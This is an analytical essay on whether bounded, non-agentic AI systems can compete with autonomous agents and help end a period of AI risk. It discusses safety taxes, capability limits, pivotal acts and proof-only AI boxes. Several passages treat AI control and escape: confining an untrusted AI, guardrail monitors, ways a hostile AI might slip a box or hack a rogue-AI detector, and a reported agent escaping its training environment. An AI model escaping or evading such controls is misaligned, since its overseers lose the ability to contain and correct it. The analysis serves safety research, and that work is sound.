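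Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. AlphaGo began as a pure predictor of human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Records of expert behaviour also lack examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A tool trained on those records may therefore fail badly outside routine cases, even if its aims are harmless.

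An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. This argument is correct if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but it applies equally to every restriction a designer might impose, since taking options away from a system can't raise the best score it could reach. We can't infer from it whether a restriction lowers performance by 1% or 90%.

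A tool could even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, considers a tool that is asked for the best plan within its owner's means. Those means include the AI, which may be the owner's most effective resource, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. The system can reach this conclusion without wanting power, simply by answering the question accurately. The owner can refuse, but will know how much they give up by doing so.

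### How much autonomy buyers need

Branwen's point about speed applies most strongly to designs in which a person approves or carries out every action, such as Karnofsky's tool. Most of the other bounded designs don't require this. High-frequency trading programs are some of the most autonomous software in use, yet firms tightly limit what orders they can place. A task system or a low-impact system could likewise work at full speed within its limits.

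The argument about learning also has limited force against bounded designs, because most of the choices on Branwen's list take place inside a computer. A network that selects its training photographs or sets how long it computes doesn't affect anything outside the computer, and AlphaGo played itself on simulated boards. Developers could allow all of this and still keep the system from acting in the world. The exception is knowledge that comes only from real experiments, as with the alloy. Even there, the Scaffold would choose the tests in the Scientist AI design.

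Another reply is that buyers pay for reliability. Take a job worth $100 to the buyer. An agent working alone fails 5% of the time. If a person checks its work for $20, it fails 1% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer a further *L* dollars, the average value of a job is

agent alone: 95 − 0.05*L*
agent with a check: 79 − 0.01*L*.

The buyer breaks even on the check when a failure costs $400 (*L* = 400) and will pay for it when a failure costs more, so we should expect tighter limits in medicine and aviation than in advertising.

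But buyers count only their own losses, so a disaster that would harm everyone barely affects their choice. They also learn about failures by seeing them, so they will demand protection against an error that happens every week but pay little for protection against one that has never happened. This seriously limits the reply, because bounded designs exist mainly to prevent failures that have never happened.

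Many jobs need little autonomy or breadth, so Drexler expected narrow services to win on cost. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, and that this will bring more investment in efficient models for particular domains. A company that sorts a million invoices, for example, wants a cheap program that behaves the same way every time. This creates a good market for modest bounded systems. The first system far beyond human ability, however, will be expensive to build, and its owner will want to recover the cost by using it for the most valuable work.

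### From chat to agents

In 2023, the leading AI products were chat systems, which answered one message and waited for the next. Early in 2025, Mateusz wrote that their effect on the economy was still limited, because fitting a model into a new application took a lot of human work.

AI companies have shifted quickly towards agents. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, coding and agentic tasks had taken Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models now handle tasks that would take a person eight to twelve hours. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies are making their AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

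*From AGI to ASI* predicts that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. It accepts that superhuman ability may not strictly require agency, and mentions oracles, the Scientist AI and myopic systems as ways to separate the two. But human feedback is slow and expensive, which the paper says creates constant economic and practical pressure to use less of it.

The record from 2023 to 2026 supports the economic half of Branwen's argument well. It also weakens the reply about reliability, because customers kept buying agents in a year when agents broke into real computer systems. But the record isn't a fair test of bounded designs, because no one has yet offered buyers a bounded general system of similar ability. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. AlphaFold, the one bounded system that clearly beat its rivals,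 did so when no general agent could do the same job.

### What three months of lead can buy

We can measure a restriction's safety tax as the number of days its developer would need to make up for the lost ability. If the developer's lead over unrestricted rivals is longer than that, it can keep the restriction and stay ahead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated one such lead. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so they show what people can have without any restriction. On December 3, 2026, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable's score rose 31 points in those 93 days, or a third of a point a day.

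Suppose the leader is *L* days ahead, its restriction costs *c* days of ability, and its rival accepts a restriction that costs *r* days. The remaining lead is

*L* − *c* + *r*.

With a lead of *L* = 93 days, a restriction that sets the company back 15 points, or about 45 days, leaves it 48 days ahead of an unrestricted rival. One that sets it back 120 days leaves it 27 days behind a model that anyone can download. If the rival accepts the same restriction, *c* and *r* cancel, and the lead stays at 93 days however large the setback is. A company that won't accept a large setback alone may therefore be willing to accept it if its rivals do too.

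The 93-day figure depends on what we measure. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla finds a gap of 4.4 months in the length of task an agent can finish. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

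All of these leads are shorter than the two years within which Yudkowsky expected five rivals to catch up with a leader. The true lead over open-weight developers may be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. But the leader also competes with other closed companies, which are probably closer behind.

A restriction that causes a growing delay is worse for a company than one that causes a fixed delay. If a company uses its AI to build the next one, a restriction that makes the AI less useful for research slows every later generation. A company that progressed at 80% of its rivals' speed would lose a fifth of a day's lead each day, so a 93-day lead would last about fifteen months. Limits on what a finished product may do slow research less than limits on the developer's own research models, but they leave the most capable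 systems, the ones inside the company, unrestricted.

No one has measured how much capability developers would give up by using most of the bounded designs. MONA gives up some measured reward by design, and filtering training data has so far reduced capability only slightly in small models. Developers could measure the loss by training restricted and unrestricted versions of the same model, then checking how many months ago unrestricted models matched the restricted one's performance. If the restricted model were only a few weeks behind, competition would be a minor objection.

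### A nonprofit among giants

LawZero has to compete on very little money. Be Giant reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Anthropic takes in that much in less than six hours, at the rate SemiAnalysis gives. Revenue indicates what a company can afford to spend on research, though not what it actually spends.

Falling training costs give a small developer only limited help in catching up with a richer rival. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. At that rate, a developer with a thousandth of a rival's budget would reach the rival's present level after ln 1000 / ln 4.5 ≈ 4.6 years. The rival will have advanced by then, and spending across the industry is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

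LawZero's plan to sell the Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids part of this problem. Companies that buy agents have a reason to buy something that checks them, so demand for the Scientist AI would grow as agents succeed. LawZero also doesn't have to match the largest companies' models, because a guardrail can be somewhat weaker than the agent it monitors. But a guardrail would make agents safer without replacing them, so the first superhuman system could still be an agent.

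Mateusz hopes that a bounded system that delivers most of the benefits at little cost in short-term profit could replace the race to general AI as the goal people have in mind. He admits that the largest companies aren't interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded. A demonstration of such a system might persuade governments and customers even if it didn't persuade the companies.

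### Limits that everyone accepts

If a restriction is affordable only when rivals share it, its supporters need an agreement, and an agreement needs something to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a huge collection of data, and that the other methods mostly harness it. If *p*₁, …, *p_N* are the probabilities that the model gave to the *N* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

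exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would keep perplexity from falling below some value.

On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should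 be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The Canadian commentator Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. But he argues that, as the basis for a limit, it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity is measured after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems.

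For bounded systems, the push towards reinforcement learning is the most worrying of these. Ngo thought most of the risk came from open-ended reinforcement learning, and Branwen expected reinforcement learning to turn tools into agents. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could still use it to improve its agents, whereas a non-agentic predictor would have to stop improving, because its ability depends almost entirely on how well it predicts. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore restrict the Scientist AI more than its rivals.

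Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress such a limit would still allow. Among open-weight models whose underlying predictors were equally good, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would move their money to whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

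The same figure is a rough check on Branwen's claim about learning. About half of recent progress seems to come from better prediction of fixed data, without agency. The rest comes mainly from later training, which includes reinforcement learning and other methods. So agency has probably helped make models more capable, but a large part of their ability came from the kind of learning that Branwen thought would fall behind.

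An agreement would also have to include enough developers. If the leading companies accepted a limit that halved their speed and open-weight developers stayed outside it, a 93-day lead would last about 186 days. If the companies stopped completely at the limit, it would last about three months. Either way, the most capable models would then be ones that anybody could download and run without restrictions. So an agreement among a few American companies could give them time for a particular piece of safety work, but it couldn't protect a bounded design for long.

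### Pauses, national rules and public money

Companies have accepted some competitive disadvantages without an agreement. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an agent escaped the isolated environment it was training in. In August, it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports, and argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Pachocki also accepted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood.

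The September pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of the 93-day lead. It shows that a leading company will give up some time after a frightening incident, which is more than we would predict from Branwen's argument alone. A permanent restriction is a much greater sacrifice, and would have to last through periods when nothing had gone wrong. We also can't tell how much OpenAI lost, because staff can do much useful work while a training run is stopped.

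A government could impose limits on every company in its country at once, but the usual objection is that other countries would then get ahead. *From AGI to ASI* describes how competition favours states that adopt technologies that increase their power, and how development may move to places with weaker oversight. It calls aligned international rules an elusive and perhaps unrealistic target. But it also considers it plausible that large, visible accidents could make further steps towards superintelligence politically or commercially impossible, even if they were technically feasible.

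Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2024 that the United States and China don't need an agreement before setting binding safety standards for AI, like those they have for drugs and aircraft. Each would be acting in its own interest even if the other didn't set standards, because an AI that escapes control endangers the country that built it. An AI would fail the standards if its makers couldn't show that it was controllable, and companies would compete to build powerful tools instead.

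Under Tegmark's strategy, a government that believes losing control is likely no longer sees a rival's unrestricted system as an advantage, and being 27 days behind it matters less than surviving it. But a country that stops its own companies from building such a system is still exposed if another country's AI escapes, and a government that thinks its own engineers can probably keep control will still see an unrestricted system as an advantage. The strategy therefore depends on convincing both governments of the danger before either has such a system. Incidents like those of 2026 may convince them more than any argument.

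Public funding is the remaining way to avoid market pressure. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The consortium aimed for openness rather than safety limits, but it shows that a public body can meet a standard of openness that commercial developers rarely meet. A government that wanted a bounded system could bear a safety tax that would ruin a company, because it wouldn't need to sell anything. But it would still need a budget close to those of the largest companies, or exclusive access to enough of the world's chips, to reach superhuman ability before less careful developers did.

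## Whether a bounded system can end the period of risk

Even a bounded system that kept up with its rivals would achieve little unless it helped to end the period of acute risk, and ending it may require a pivotal act.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, researchers mostly used the term for good events that secure a win for humanity or make one much more likely. One candidate is to raise human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive now. Another is to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only for a time, with acceptable collateral damage. Designing molecular machines would count if it led directly to one of the other acts.

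The most detailed example is uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running their minds on computers. Suppose a behaviorist genie, which models minds only crudely, can still build molecular machines. Its operators have it build a device that uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so they could do a century of work in under four days. They might still fail to solve alignment, so uploading them wouldn't save the world by itself. But they would work much faster than everyone else and have plenty of time to check their work.

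### Aces and ordinary cards

Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards, and building more of them does not prevent someone from later building a superintelligence.

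A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either. The probability that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red, so slower dealing helps only if someone uses the extra time to change the deck.

The definition is strict because people are tempted to stretch it. Arbital gives the example of a researcher who wants an AI safety grant but would rather write about unemployed truck drivers than about controlling something smarter than people. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but unemployment is only one of many influences on whether countries get along. The uploaded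 researchers are different because there would otherwise be no uploads. Without such a test, almost anything would qualify, including Google Maps, because it could shorten alignment researchers' commutes, and a rock, because someone could use it to smash a hostile superintelligence's casing.

The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using it. If some other plan would succeed as long as humanity survived for six years after the first general AI, gaining those six years would be enough. This matters for bounded systems because one system could supply the delay and another the plan, so neither would need to be powerful enough to do both.

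### Too weak or too dangerous

According to Arbital, the central question for limited AI is which pivotal act an AI could do without certain other abilities that would make it much less safe to build. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe but useless, like Yudkowsky's sponge. But most interesting tasks seem to need general ability, and pursuing them safely can require a detailed understanding of what people value.

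In 2022, Yudkowsky claimed that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would stop anyone else from destroying the world a year later. People can't stop every dangerous AI project today because the other developers are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. An AI that succeeded would have to do things its builders couldn't work out themselves, so in his view it couldn't be safe merely because it was weak.

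His usual example of the power required is burning all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train most AI. He doesn't recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. Machines built to find and destroy the chips would have to work in a complicated, open world. Their builders also couldn't practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt. Even if the machines succeeded, the effect might not last, since factories could make more chips.

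The weak point in this argument is the step from "beyond its builders" to "dangerous". AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists couldn't work out, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger for acts that defeat opponents, since a plan that reliably overcomes resistance may also overcome the system's operators. Some candidate acts don't require defeating anyone. The table compares three of them, using rough judgements.

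| Act | What the system would need to master | How soon the act could work |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping other AI projects by force | Finding and defeating opponents anywhere in the world | Days to months |
| Running uploaded researchers | Scanning and simulating brains with new kinds of machine | Soon after the machines work |
| Greatly raising human intelligence | The biology of the brain | Years for adults, about two decades for embryos |

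Raising human intelligence looks closest to the work of a bounded drug-discovery system. Limiting the damage from mistakes would still be hard, but the system wouldn't have to outwit anyone. But a treatment for adults would need long trials, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Together, the trials and research would probably take longer than the two years Yudkowsky allows before rivals catch up.

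Uploading is faster but needs more dangerous abilities, and the knowledge it produces is also risky. One possible catastrophe Arbital lists is a brain scan detailed enough that people discover how the cortex works and quickly build a brain-like AI with the wrong values. A computer that could run a human mind 10,000 times faster than normal would also be very useful to anyone building an unrestricted AI.

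### A system that only proves theorems

The most extreme attempt to avoid the dilemma is a system that outputs nothing but proofs. Arbital describes a dialogue in which Alice proposes ever tighter ways to confine an untrusted question-answering AI, and Bob looks for ways it could escape. They end with an AI that tries to use the standard axioms of set theory to prove a theorem chosen in advance. A simple program checks the proof, reports only whether it is valid, and discards it.

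The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, so the operators can rely on a positive answer even if the AI is hostile. Bob agrees that the confinement might work, but says the system is now useless for making the world safe. When Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, Bob asks how that would save the world.

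He adds that alignment researchers almost never know which theorem they need. Most of the work is thinking up the theorems, so the box would have advanced their field by perhaps a week or a month. Alice then proposes that the system suggest theorems too. But that would let it influence how people design AI, and Bob fears it could hide a trap in a design whose proof is valid.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky, aims to get more out of the same box by using interactive proofs, in which a checker asks a much more powerful prover a series of partly random questions and accepts its claim only if the answers fit together. The checker will almost certainly catch a prover that defends a false claim. In principle, this method covers every yes-or-no problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately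 with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes.

The operators can extract a complete answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose engineers number about a million possible designs for a part and define exactly what makes one acceptable. They ask whether any acceptable design has a number below 500,000, then keep halving the range, and after twenty questions they have the lowest-numbered acceptable design. Since the checker confirms each answer, a hostile system can only refuse to answer and can't steer them to a design of its choice.

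This is an improvement on an oracle that picks its own answer, but the engineers still have to define "acceptable" mathematically. If they forget to rule out a toxic coating, the lowest-numbered design may have one, though no one will have chosen it for that reason. They can write such a definition for a circuit or a piece of software, but nobody knows how to write one for "this plan will stop all dangerous AI projects", because the plan's success depends on what people will do.

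### What the proofs of 2026 show

Arbital listed events too small to count as pivotal, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a cure for cancer and a billion dollars made on the stock market. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof came as computer-checkable code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the code ran to roughly 17 million lines and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

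The old judgement has held so far. The proof was a major achievement in mathematics, but AI companies went on competing as before. It does, however, support the idea behind Alice's box. Reading the code at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, so the experts who endorsed the proof relied on the checker, not on reading the code or trusting Claude.

The proof is weaker evidence that a system limited to proofs could do the same. Although the output was narrow, Claude is a general model. Alpöge also guided the search and published all the code, whereas the box would have released only a single "yes". The proof therefore doesn't settle whether developers could build a theorem prover that isn't an agent.

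Results on cryptography come closer to affecting the rest of the world. Lattice cryptography is a leading method for protecting data from future quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack that Anthropic found on lattices with a particular algebraic structure. Current American standards use lattices of this kind. The attack's running time grows roughly as

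*n*^(*c* log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured component and *c* is a constant if the number of components stays fixed. With logarithms to base 2, this is 2^(*c*(log *n*)²). Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64*c* to 81*c*, an increase of about 27%. If the cost grew exponentially with *n*, the exponent would double. Enlarging the components therefore adds much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

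The attack has no practical use yet. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. But the panel expects improvements to the attack soon, and doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Other results in the same collection strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure, so mathematical output can help defenders as well as attackers.

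A second discovery had more immediate effects. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on December 2 American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The next day, Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

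Bob was therefore too quick to treat mathematics as one more contribution to a large pool. Some mathematical results directly affect systems that whole countries rely on. However, these results only make it more urgent to replace some encryption, which would not stop any AI project. They also show that a proof guarantees only that a statement is true. A correct proof that an attack works is dangerous because it is correct, so operators of a proof-only system would still have to choose its theorems carefully.

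### One lab or many institutions

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) objects to plans in which a company with safe general AI uses it to shut down all other projects by force, with methods that could include hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, mass media campaigns and threats. He worries that such a plan would harm the company long before the company could carry it out.

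The company would need staff who accept a hostile stance towards everyone else, so other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, its employees would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Yudkowsky worries about what operators would be tempted to do with a powerful system, but these harms begin with the intention alone.

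Critch agrees that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an AI that kills everyone. But he denies that the first company has to stop the others itself. He thinks that well before the company has general AI, it will probably develop surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to develop those methods.

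If Critch is right, a bounded system has much less to do. It could supply evidence or one tool, and governments could do the enforcing. According to one commenter, a plan needs less technical ability if its backers have more political ability. The commenter would also make potentially dangerous AIs as weak as the job allows, just as a phone app should have as few permissions as practical.

Another commenter replies that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because calling something the United Nations' job does little good if nobody can make the United Nations care. People who favour unilateral acts often know the drawbacks, but they have even less hope of persuading governments.

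The cryptography disclosures are a small test of Critch's idea. Companies showed governments what their systems had found, and officials acted on it. This supports the idea, but the officials already had a remedy and a timetable. Even so, American agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing their cryptography, Matishak and Martin report, with deadlines for the most important systems in 2030 and 2031. Britain's cyber agency insisted that its 2030 deadline wasn't optional, but didn't bring it forward. Halting a profitable technology would be much harder than replacing a cipher, and governments might have only a couple of years to do it.

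In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act is enough, and takes it as a reason not to rely on any single actor. He favors a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices and several states might install them. The change could happen gradually, and nobody would have to fear one lab's plan to remake the world.

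Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he uses "burn all GPUs" as an example to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening because it is vaguer. His questions are fair, since spreading the work among many states doesn't reduce the force or surveillance needed if some of them refuse.

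Commenters also discussed whether a superhuman AI could hack such a system. One who knows computer security argued that engineers can already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, by giving them fixed code, backup hardware and very few inputs. Another replied that a detector for rogue AI would be different, because it must process messy data from many computers and receive regular updates. So the switch that disables the hardware could be a simple bounded device, but the part that decides when to use it probably couldn't. A false alarm could also amount to firing a missile, possibly into another country, because the pulse devices might well use explosives.

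### Buying time by gentler means

A commenter on Critch's earlier post asks why a safe AI would need to stop other projects. The commenter suggests it could instead deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, or help rivals reach compromises, but later concedes a major limitation: a cautious project may lose its lead to less cautious ones. These gentler measures could be carried out by weaker systems than a pivotal act requires, but each provides only a limited amount of time.

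The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the risk of their actions. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes a stricter rule, that even an AI no one understands must supply a proof that its recommended action is safe. Cheap, reliable hardware would check the proof, so the AI that wrote it wouldn't need to be aligned. The paper argues that where no such proof exists, malicious AIs will very likely find the weakness and exploit it.

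The proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. Suppose an AI must prove that a change to a power grid will never cut off a hospital. If the engineers' model omits a line that feeds the hospital, the hospital can lose power even if the proof is valid. *Provably safe systems* holds that people can model social systems precisely too, which is much harder to believe than the same claim about software.

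Guards also protect people only from the projects that install them. Suppose all projects together carry a 20% chance of catastrophe a year, so the average wait for one is five years. If guards stop 90% of catastrophes but cover only half of the risk, the chance falls to 11% and the average wait rises to about nine years. Perfect guards covering the same half would extend it only to ten. If the 90% guards covered nine-tenths of the risk, the wait would be about 26 years. Extending guards to more of the risk therefore helps more than perfecting them, but the most careless developers are the least likely to install them.

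**Speeding up alignment research.** A proof-only system shortens just one part of the work. If solving alignment would take five years, and proving and checking theorems make up a fifth of that, even an instant prover would save only one year. A broader assistant could save more, but it would probably speed up other AI research too. Suppose alignment needs five years and the nearest dangerous system is two years away. An assistant that doubled the speed of both would leave alignment needing two and a half years with only one year available. The assistant helps only if it speeds up safety research more than other AI research, which is a reason to prefer a system built to prove statements about safety over a general one.

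A superhuman AI mathematician might make agreements to limit AI easier to verify. Countries and companies that sign such agreements need to check each other without trusting each other, and an interactive proof doesn't require the checker to trust the prover. In principle, a developer could prove that it had trained a model exactly as declared without revealing the model. Producing such a proof now takes far more computation than the training, and the AI might find more efficient methods. But many of these proofs rely on cryptography, so discoveries that weaken encryption could also weaken the agreements. The proofs also cover only the computers that a developer declares, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips.

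Suppose inspectors could monitor every large computer cluster, and the smallest monitored cluster were a hundred times too small to train a dangerous system. If the computation needed for training keeps falling about 4.5-fold a year, the rate that *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a cluster just below the monitored size could train the dangerous system after ln 100 / ln 4.5 ≈ 3.1 years. The agreement could gain more time by covering smaller clusters or by also slowing research into better algorithms. Three years would be far longer than the 93-day lead over open-weight models, but too short for most plans to raise human intelligence.

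Combining such measures might give a slow pivotal act enough time, but people disagree about whether small improvements add up in this way. In the comments on "*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*", a critic of the term compares AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power plant, which depends on defence in depth and only rarely on a heroic act. The reply is that AI is a new kind of event, and that no smooth process will lead to a good outcome unless people deliberately do something large.

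The deck of cards shows why the gradual approach requires a low risk per card. Forty cards that each raise the share of red aces by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 90%, as large an increase as many pivotal acts would bring. But if each new card brings a 2% chance of an ace, the chance of getting through all forty without one is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If gentler measures halved the risk per card to 1%, that chance would rise to about 67%.
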